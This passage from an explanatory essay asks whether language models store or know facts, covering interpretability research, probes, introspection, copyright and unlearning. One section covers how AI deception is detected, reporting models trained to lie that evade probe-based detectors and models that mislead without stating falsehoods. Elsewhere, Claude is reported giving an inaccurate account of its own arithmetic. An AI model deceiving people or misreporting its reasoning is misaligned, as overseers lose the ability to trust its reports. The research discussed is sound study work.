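The dot stands for a sum of products that is large when the input vector points in the same direction as the key, and f is a simple function that suppresses weak matches. A neuron whose key strongly matches the input adds a large multiple of its value to the vector. For instance, a neuron whose key matches landmarks in the northwestern United States might make "Seattle" more probable.

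Mor Geva and colleagues proposed this reading in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021). They collected the training passages that most strongly activated particular neurons in a 16-layer model. Passages that activated the same lower-layer neuron often ended with the same word, while those that activated the same upper-layer neuron tended to share a topic, such as television shows. But unlike a table, which returns one row, these layers added up the values of many neurons at once. In at least 68% of the examples, a layer's combined prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it.

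In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva and another group of colleagues followed a fact through all the layers. For the Space Needle, their account would run roughly as follows:

1. Early layers combine "Space" and "Needle" into a representation of one landmark. Feed-forward layers add many of its attributes to the vector at "Needle", whatever the question is.
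2. Attention brings information about the relation, here the location in a city, to the last token of the input.
3. Later attention layers use it to pick out the matching attribute, and "Seattle" becomes the most probable next token.

If a fact has a location in the weights, an engineer should be able to find and change it there. Kevin Meng and colleagues tried this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" until the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored the original internal activity in one place at a time. Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the name often brought the answer back. They therefore treated a feed-forward layer there as a memory that maps keys to values, and changed its weights so that one key produced a new value, while disturbing other keys as little as possible. After they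 edited the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also gave answers consistent with Rome to differently worded prompts.

Later work cast doubt on whether the tracing had found where a fact is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between the layers that tracing identifies and the layers where edits work best. They could often change a fact by editing a layer where, according to the tracing, it was not stored. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can override an answer, but not that the answer came from there.

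Roi Cohen and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) that edits also did not reliably spread to related facts. If an edit gives a man a new son, the model's answer about the son's siblings should change too, but the edited models often kept the old answers. In this respect they did behave like a table, where changing one row leaves the others as they were.

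### What single neurons contribute

For years, most researchers doubted that they could read such memories one neuron at a time. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts before studying them.

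Late in 2026, several groups argued that neurons are easier to read than this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata attributes many odd combinations to growth during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the whole account a working hypothesis.

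In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they explain that a neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation.

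In one of Shone and Dunlap's examples, a neuron in a Llama model makes "John" more probable both when the input concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it concerns a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. A table of facts would have a separate row for each, but the model uses the same neuron for both, and other neurons have to represent the difference between the Gospel and the program. Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so facts were spread across many neurons but still interpretable.

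Researchers disagree about how many neurons a model needs at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialized parts of one Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate. Even if the estimate holds, a prediction that draws on 286,000 small contributions is not much like reading one row of a table.

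### A network that adds by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues explain almost completely how one small network gets answers it was never given. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which counting restarts from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30% of them.

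The model first memorized the training answers, so it soon answered all the training questions correctly but almost none of the others. After thousands more passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other questions rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

By then the network was treating numbers as rotations. A 12-hour clock works on the same principle, with easier arithmetic. Each hour is 30°, so 7 is a 210° turn and 8 is a 240° turn. Together they make 450°, a full circle plus 90°, so the hand points to 3. That is the right answer, because 7 + 8 = 15 and 15 − 12 = 3.

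A network has no clock hand to turn, but it can store the cosine and sine of each number's angle and combine them by the school formulas for the sum of two angles:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look up 7 | cos 210°, sin 210° | −0.866, −0.5 |
| Look up 8 | cos 240°, sin 240° | −0.5, −0.866 |
| Cosine of the sum | (−0.866)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.866) | 0 |
| Sine of the sum | (−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.866)(−0.866) | 1 |

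The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and 90°. On the clock, 3 scores 1, its neighbors 2 and 4 score 0.866, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbors are about 3° apart, so the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbors 0.998, too close for a reliable choice. The network instead used five rotations of different speeds. On the fastest, adding 1 turns the hand by about 166°. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbors score about −2. No wrong answer can reach 5, because it would have to line up on all five circles.

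The researchers checked this account by removing parts of the network's activity. Removing any of the five rotations made its predictions worse, while removing the activity at all other speeds improved them.

The mechanism contains a small lookup table. The network stores a position for each of the 113 numbers and calculates the rest, so it does not need to store 12,769 answers. Its training also blurs the contrast between looking up and working out, because the network did both for part of that time. The rotations developed gradually while the memorized answers were still producing the correct output on the training questions. A penalty on large weights later removed the memorized answers.

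Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that small changes to a network's design can lead it to learn a different procedure for the same task and still give the same answers, as one would expect from Block's argument.

### Two-step questions and sums in Claude

A network that only does addition is far easier to analyze than a commercial one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to analyze a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second, more interpretable model to imitate Claude's internal activity, traced which parts influenced which, and tested the results by intervening in Claude itself.

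One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The tracing found activity that represented Texas, which the prompt does not mention, and found that this activity, together with activity for "capital", raised the probability of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model took the intermediate step and did not just store "Austin" as the answer to that question, as a table could. The tracing also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the answer came partly from a stored association and partly from combining two facts.

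To add 36 and 59, Claude used two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described the carry-the-1 method taught in schools, which is how people explain sums in its training text but does not match the traced computation.

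Both the lookup claim and its denial are partly right about this sum. A table of all sums of two numbers below 100 needs 10,000 entries, while a table of last digits needs only 100. Claude's stored fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5 was also active when the model was predicting the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960. The year is 1959 + 36, or 1995, although the citation contains no explicit addition problem.

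Lindsey and colleagues say that the method behind these results gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there it captured only a fraction of what the model was doing.

Work on open models suggests that they use such narrow rules for much of their arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked for the neurons that matter most for arithmetic in several models, including Llama 3 8B. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range or a result with a certain last digit, and raised the probability of all the answers that fit it. The rules give an answer in combination. For example, a rule for results in the 90s and a rule for results ending in 5 together leave only 95. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics" and distinguished it from both memorized answers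 and a general algorithm. When they switched off the neurons for one pattern, the model failed mainly on problems that fit the pattern.

Researchers still only partly understand how language models add. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that three medium-sized models arrange numbers along a spiral and add them partly by rotation, much as Nanda's small network does. Rotations and narrow rules may describe the same neurons, since a neuron that responds to every tenth number also fits a circle with ten positions.

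### Separating memorization from reasoning

If a model both stores answers and works them out, researchers might be able to remove one ability and keep the other. Jack Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire tried this in 2025, in work the company lists as *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*.

Curvature here measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move slightly in a given direction. Suppose one direction matters only for a single memorized passage, and a small move along it raises the loss on that passage by 5 bits. Averaged over a million passages, the rise is 0.000005 bits, so the direction looks almost flat. Another direction may serve a skill the model uses on almost every passage. If a small move along it raises the loss by 0.01 bits per passage, the average rise is 2,000 times as large. The researchers therefore removed the parts of the weights that lay in the flattest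 directions.

In an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, exact recitation of memorized passages fell from nearly 100% to 3.4%. The edited models performed at 95% to 106% of their original level on tests of logical reasoning, but at only about 66% to 86% on arithmetic and on factual questions that they had to answer without a source text.

The drop on factual questions is expected if the model stores facts much as it stores passages. The drop on arithmetic is more surprising, since people think of arithmetic as a standard example of reasoning. The researchers suggest that models of this size may have memorized many sums, or that exact calculation may depend on directions in the weights that little else uses. The second explanation would fit the narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues found. A rule about numbers ending in 6 and 9 generalizes to countless sums but is irrelevant to most text,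 so on average it looks as flat as a memorized passage. The method separates widely used directions from rarely used ones, which is close to separating reasoning from memory but not the same.

Yetman's argument predicts mixtures of this kind. He accepts that models sometimes just look things up, as people do when they recite something learned by rote. But he claims that in other cases they probably use representations, which are internal states that carry information about something and that the model relies on in its behavior. The experiment with Texas and California is the sort of test he has in mind, because when the researchers changed the internal state, the answer changed to match.

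Storing exceptions may be part of learning a rule well. A learner of English needs a rule for "walked" and a separate memory for "went". In *Rules-and-facts model for simultaneous generalization and memorization in neural networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) used a simplified mathematical model and found that spare capacity lets a network learn a rule and memorize its exceptions at the same time. Ghosh and colleagues' models memorized some strings of an artificial language before they had fully learned it. When the researchers temporarily showed a model fewer of the strings it had already learned, it memorized less and usually learned the language better.

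### Whether a model can return only what it was given

The broadest conclusion people draw from comparing a model to a table is that a model trained on human writing could never produce a result people did not already have. They reason that a table can only give back what somebody put in.

AI-written mathematics from the autumn of 2026 contradicts this. On October 26, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that its AI had found. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof in the language Lean. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.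 Many published results had assumed the hypothesis, so a system that returned the prevailing view in its training text would have endorsed it.

Four weeks later, both companies released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas require. In the same week, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they credited the main ideas entirely to an OpenAI model and said their own part was checking and simplifying.

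These proofs probably recombine known techniques, as most human proofs do. If a defender of the comparison counts that as "only what it was given", the phrase now means that new results are built from known techniques, rather than that the results were in the training data. That sets no obvious limit on what a model can find. Blind recombination could not have produced the proofs, even with a proof checker to discard the failures, because the calculation at the start of this section gives 10⁹⁴ possibilities for just 20 tokens, and a proof is far longer. The models must have been giving useful steps a much higher probability than useless ones, in arguments that nobody had written before.

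This evidence is about what the strongest systems can do with a great deal of computing. It does not show that a model worked out any particular answer. For example, a chatbot that correctly proves a textbook theorem may well be repeating the textbook's proof.

Even experts can mistake retrieval for discovery. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had done a useful search and found published papers that he had missed, but it had not solved the problems itself.

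A biology dispute in September 2026 was harder to resolve. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, copies of the model working with tools, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a previously unknown enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that scientists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that the team had shared that work with Claude.

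If Anthropic had trained Claude on the team's conversations, the discovery might have come partly from its training data. The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

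The overlap could also be innocent, because the enzyme system was in the DNA databases all along and two groups looking for relatives of CRISPR may find the same one. The match therefore can't show whether Claude's finding was independent, and neither could a laboratory test of what the enzymes do, which was still unknown in early October. An outside investigator would need to search the training data to find out whether Claude had encountered the Copenhagen work. To check Mestre's suspicion about human guidance, the investigator would also need the full set of instructions that people gave the agents before and during those 21 hours.

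## What it means to say that a model knows something

A person who knows that Paris is the capital of France can say so when asked, use the fact to book the right train, and tell you that they know it. In a language model these abilities can come apart, so "the model knows X" can mean at least four different things:

| What the speaker may mean | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The model answers correctly | Ask for X in several wordings, with no search tool and no hint in the input |
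| Someone can read X from its internal activity | Train a probe (a simple classifier) on other facts and check whether it also works on X |
| The model uses X in different tasks | Change the internal activity that carries X and check whether the answers to various questions change to match |
| The model can tell that it has X | Compare its stated confidence, or its report about itself, with the results of the other tests |

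An argument about copyright or honesty can go wrong by establishing one of these and then relying on another.

### Facts that work in only one direction

A model's answer can depend on which way round someone asks the question. For *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the description before the name. The model was right 96.7% of the time when a question gave the description and asked for the name, as in training, but only 0.1% of the time when it gave the name and asked for the description.

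In another set of facts, the training sentences put the name first. When the model was then given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Next-token training explains the pattern fairly well, because training on the sentence about Hawthorne rewards the model for predicting his name after the description, but never for predicting the description after his name.

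GPT-4 named a parent of 79% of the celebrities in a list of 1,000, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold personal information, but Llama models without such training showed a similar gap. GPT-4 could easily reverse a statement about someone's parent if it was in the input, so it had the skill but could not reliably apply it to facts in its weights.

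The reversal curse comes from ordinary training rather than a limit on what neural networks can do. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that it persists even after training on trillions of tokens because many facts are rare in any text collection. They reduced it by training on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training on facts in both orders largely removes the curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), changing the training data was enough, even for a transformer with a single layer.

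A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may still store it as two separate facts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested Google's small Gemma 3 4B model on invented celebrities. After standard training, its accuracy on reversed questions was near 0%. Training it to restore hidden parts of each sentence raised this to 45%. However, a simple classifier could not distinguish the change in the model's internal representation between a fact and its reverse from the change between unrelated facts. The researchers concluded that the model had probably stored two separate entries, although their test would have missed a more complicated link.

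### How a probe works

To build a probe for truth, researchers first collect statements that they can confidently label true or false. They feed each statement to the model and record the vector at its last word, usually in a late layer, because only that position has received information from the whole sentence. Then they train a classifier to predict the label from the vector alone. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

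probe output = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the model's vector, w and b are the probe's weights, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose h is (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), w is (1, −2, 0.4) and b is 0. The sum is 0.2 + 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.4, which σ turns into 0.92, so the probe labels the statement true. Training changes only w and b, not the language model. The last step is to test the probe on statements that were not in its training data.

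### Answers that a model has but does not give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to look for facts that a model holds but does not state. They defined knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe. If the probe gives a clearly higher K than any output-based score, the model has what the researchers call hidden knowledge. One of their examples was the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these results:

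| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

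The model would usually write "BMW", yet the probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each from three open models. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than the best output-based score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries.

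The researchers say that a model "perfectly knows" such an answer, which is a strong claim when the probe only ranks it above the others. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" less than an even chance of being correct, and "Volvo" only 8%. The probe may also have learned to recognize the model's first choices rather than correct answers, because its correct training examples were all first choices and its wrong ones were less likely samples. But that can't explain the 9% of cases in which it gave the top rank to an answer the model almost never produced.

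### What else a probe might detect

A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated an earlier experiment on a Llama model with about 30 billion weights. Probes trained on statements about cities, animals and other subjects classified scientific statements with up to 83% accuracy. On negated versions of those scientific statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than chance. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%.

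The probes had evidently learned something other than truth, perhaps "true and contains no negation". Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and therefore labels a cow on a beach as a camel. More varied training data can remove some of these shortcuts. But researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and most of those are widely believed and easy to find in textbooks, so a probe that detects whether a statement is commonly believed would do well on the same data.

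Another method trains probes without labels by requiring their probabilities to be consistent. If a probe gives "The earth is flat" a probability of 0.1, it should give "The earth is not flat" 0.9. But a probe can meet this requirement perfectly by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method, their probes mostly did this and were 50% to 57% accurate.

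Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, identify three flawed assumptions in existing probing methods. They propose a probe with more than two categories, so that it doesn't have to label every statement "true" or "false".

Even a probe that tracks truth reliably may extract information that the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about stock prices. That person can forecast prices well by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or invest according to them.

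### Changing the activity

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information by changing the activity and watching the output. Yetman uses a map of Toronto to explain why this is the right test. Someone who only soaks up spilled milk with the map is using the paper, but not its information about streets. If they navigate by it, redrawing a street will change their route. Likewise, if a model uses the information in an internal state, altering that state should change the model's behavior in a way that fits what the state supposedly represents.

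Claude's internal activity for Texas passed this test in the experiment on state capitals. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark applied the test to truth in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They found a direction in the activity of Llama models that separated true statements from false ones. Shifting the activity along this direction made the models treat false statements as true and vice versa.

These experiments answer the objection that models never use what probes find, but they don't validate every probe. Gekhman and colleagues' main results come from reading the model's activity without changing it, so they show that information was available but not that the model used it. Interventions also show effects only on the tasks that researchers try. A direction that affects how a model labels simple statements might not affect the medical advice the same model gives.

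### Confidence and familiar names

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration alone doesn't show which answers a model knows. The three models in Gekhman and colleagues' study answered about 21% of the questions correctly with greedy decoding. A model with that accuracy would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer 21% confidence. For its confidence to indicate which answers it knew, that confidence would also have to be higher for correct answers than for mistakes.

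A model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to an answer or the number it gives when asked how confident it is. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models' probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows good calibration on such questions before the training that turned the model into a chat assistant, and much worse calibration afterwards. Gekhman and colleagues asked their models to state confidence on scales up to 1, 10 and 100, but all three scales worked poorly in their setting. The best output-based score was the probability of the word "True". The models' probabilities therefore contained information about correctness that their stated confidence did not.

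In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers traced part of the mechanism that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku decline to answer a question. Activity that favors declining is on by default, and a familiar name triggers other activity that suppresses it. The model says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines to name a sport for the invented Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially turned on the activity for familiar names, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

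The mechanism can also fail without interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. According to the researchers, his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not supply a correct title. This partly explains why the model invents answers. It responds to the familiarity of a name, and it usually, but not always, has the answer when the name is familiar.

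### Reports about internal states

A model may describe its own workings by repeating how people describe theirs, as Claude did when it claimed to have added two numbers by carrying the 1. To check such reports, researchers need to know what is happening inside the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore added a vector for a known concept to Claude's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. He got the vector for "all caps" by subtracting Claude's activity on a control prompt from its activity on a prompt with text in capitals.

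At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

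Most trials failed. In one, after an injection of "ocean", the model answered that it had no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm. The concept had affected the output, but the model did not report it. In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's answer where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model normally called it an accident. If he had also injected activity for "bread" beforehand, the model accepted the word as intended. Its report depended on an internal state, but a researcher could alter that state to make the report false.

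Lindsey counts a model's report about its own internal state as genuine introspection only if the report is accurate and depends causally on that state, without the influence passing through the model's earlier output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, a condition he did not demonstrate directly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adds evidence of the causal link. When its experiments changed hidden activity but kept the visible text the same, the reports changed.

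Philosophers also ask whether a model has privileged access, meaning a way of finding out about itself that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. You can know you are hungry without watching your own behavior, while other people have to infer it from what you do or say. Some models can correctly report their temperature, a setting that controls how random their sampling is. But another model that reads the same text can guess it equally well, so the report doesn't require privileged access.

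*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. In one study it describes, models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. By contrast, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers who train a model to interpret internal activity usually get better results if they start from the model that produced that activity.

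The ability to report a state can also develop separately from the ability to use it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned to make correct decisions long before they could faithfully report on them, and then the reports improved suddenly. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected what they call a pain state, a pattern of activity that need not involve any feeling. The state changed the model's behavior, a probe could read it, and the researchers could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, the model reported the state at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in control conditions.

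### Whether knowing excludes storing

Disney, Universal and other studios sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, alleging among other things that its model stores their pictures. In TechnoLlama's *Disney and Universal sue Midjourney for copyright infringement*, Andrés Guadamuz called the storage claim technically incorrect. He wrote that image models "know what a stormtrooper looks like and can reproduce it", but he did not think this amounted to storage. He still expected Disney to win because many of the outputs seemed to him to infringe, and he accepted that the storage question might not affect the result.

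Guadamuz is right that a model can draw a stormtrooper without having stored a particular film frame. Training can extract the shape of the helmet and the pattern of the armor from many pictures, and the model can then combine them with a new pose and background. But knowing something does not exclude storing it. A person who knows a poem by heart has stored its words in memory. Memorizing the poem does not infringe copyright because a memory is not a material object that counts as a copy. That reason does not apply to a file of weights.

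Copyright can also protect a distinctive character apart from any single picture. For a stormtrooper, the general information about the helmet and armor may be what the studio owns. The test is therefore whether the weights supply the protected design when the prompt doesn't describe it. Smit entered only "Uderzo", the name of the artist who drew Asterix and Obelix, into OpenAI's video generator Sora and repeatedly got pictures of the two characters.

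Smit argues that lawyers who say "know" and "memorize" avoid the words "store" and "copy", which describe acts that copyright can forbid. He compares the models to piano rolls. In the early 20th century, manufacturers successfully argued in the United States and Germany that a roll was not a copy of a composition, since nobody could read the music in its holes. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gave composers control over such devices in 1908. Saying that a player piano "knew" the tune would have described what it could play without settling whether the roll contained a copy.

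### What a charge of deception requires

When a model gives a false answer, safety evaluators sometimes say that it knew the truth. To accuse it of deception, they have to show that it used the information that its answer was false. A correct answer to the same question in another conversation is not enough, because a small change in wording or chance in sampling may explain the difference. A probe that ranks the true answer higher is not enough either. In the Volvo example, the probe favored the correct answers, but Gemma's "BMW" was still a mistake, and nothing suggests that the model wrote "BMW" because it was wrong.

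An evaluator could look for stronger evidence by changing the internal activity that marks the answer as false and checking whether the model still gives that answer. Removing any incentive to mislead should also make the false answer less common. But using the information is necessary for deception, not sufficient. A model that writes a liar's lines for a play also relies on the difference between true and false, yet it deceives nobody. Deception also requires that the model was working toward a false belief in its audience.

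A model could select misleading answers without being able to report that it is doing so, because it may lack reliable access to that process. Its confession or denial is therefore weak evidence of whether it is misleading.

Lie detectors based on probes do not yet meet this standard. *Did you lie?*, a study of four detectors, points out that a fair test needs models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, and that most existing test models do not qualify. The researchers trained 13 new models, using the models' written reasoning as evidence of what they believed. The detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but every detector based on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training.

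A perfect detector of false statements would also miss some deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models could reliably mislead without producing false statements. A car seller can deceive a buyer in the same way by truthfully saying that the car passed its last inspection but omitting that its brakes have since failed.

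### Whether "know" is literally true

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, recommends the opposite wording from Guadamuz. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he accepts that a model "stores" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but objects to saying that it knows anything. If someone said that Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda, we would take it as a figure of speech. Shanahan argues that belief in the full sense requires the ability to tell truth from falsehood, and that a bare model only predicts which words are likely to follow others.

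Levinstein and Herrmann reply that predicting words does not rule out tracking the truth. An investor may care only about making money, but she still needs beliefs about companies to do it. Tracking the truth may likewise help a model predict text. They do not conclude that models have beliefs, and regard whether they do as largely a question for experiments.

The experiments that change a model's internal activity give some support to this reply. People can read information from an encyclopedia, but the encyclopedia does not use that information. Claude differed from an encyclopedia in this respect, because its answer about the state capital depended on an internal representation of Texas. Shanahan can still object that using information is not the same as caring whether it is true, since much of the text that a model learns to predict is false. But his objection is to the bare model, and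 a system that runs code, finds an error and corrects its answer comes closer to what he requires.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the literal use of such words in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from the ordinary observation that chatbots answer questions, which they take to be literally true. They then argue that answering implies knowledge, and knowledge implies belief. The experiments on models cast doubt on these links between mental capacities, because a model can name Tom Cruise's mother and fail to name her son. But people's knowledge has gaps too. Gekhman and colleagues compare a model's hidden answers to a word on the tip of the tongue, and people still say that someone in that state knows the word. Cappelen and Dever can therefore accept all the failures and still say that the model knows some things, as long as they do not infer from one correct answer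 that it has the other abilities a person would have.

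## Whether knowledge can be deleted from a model or kept out of it

Proposals to limit what a model knows usually rely on one of two analogies. The first treats knowledge as a file on a disk, which a court or regulator can order the developer to erase. This works only if someone can find the item and remove it without disturbing anything else. The second treats knowledge as a book in a library, where the developer can leave a dangerous book off the shelf by filtering the training data. That keeps the knowledge out only if readers cannot piece together the book's contents from the other books.

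### Erasing data from a trained model

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been part of its training. Researchers took it up around 2016 as a way to comply with the GDPR, which gives people the right to have companies delete their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often apply this right to trained models too, though that reading is still debated. California's privacy law gives a business 45 days to answer a deletion request, or 90 with an extension. That is usually enough time to delete data from a customer database, but it may not be enough to remove it from a model.

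The only sure way to remove someone's records from a model is to delete them from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call this the "gold standard". It is extremely expensive for a large model, and thousands of people might request it, though a developer could collect their requests and retrain once. The developer also has to decide what to delete. If a woman asks a company to remove pictures of herself, it is unclear whether that includes a family photograph or a street scene with her in the background.

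Some methods organize training from the start so that the developer has to redo only part of it after a deletion request. They cannot help with a model already trained in the ordinary way, and they are hard to use on today's largest models.

Even a fully retrained model may produce information that the developer removed. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one woman's records. The model has still learned from similar people how health varies with age or address, so a user who supplies those details about her may get a correct guess about her illness. Retraining solves the problem if she objected to the company using her records without consent, but not if she objected to strangers being able to find out about her health.

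### Suppressing the output

Most unlearning methods for language models take less computation because they only make unwanted output less likely. The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse. In the earlier example of a training step, the program lowered a weight from 0.300 to 0.280 because that reduced the loss on a sentence. To unlearn the sentence, the program moves the weight the other way, to 0.320, and the loss rises. The model uses the same weights for many other texts, so too many of these steps damage the whole model.

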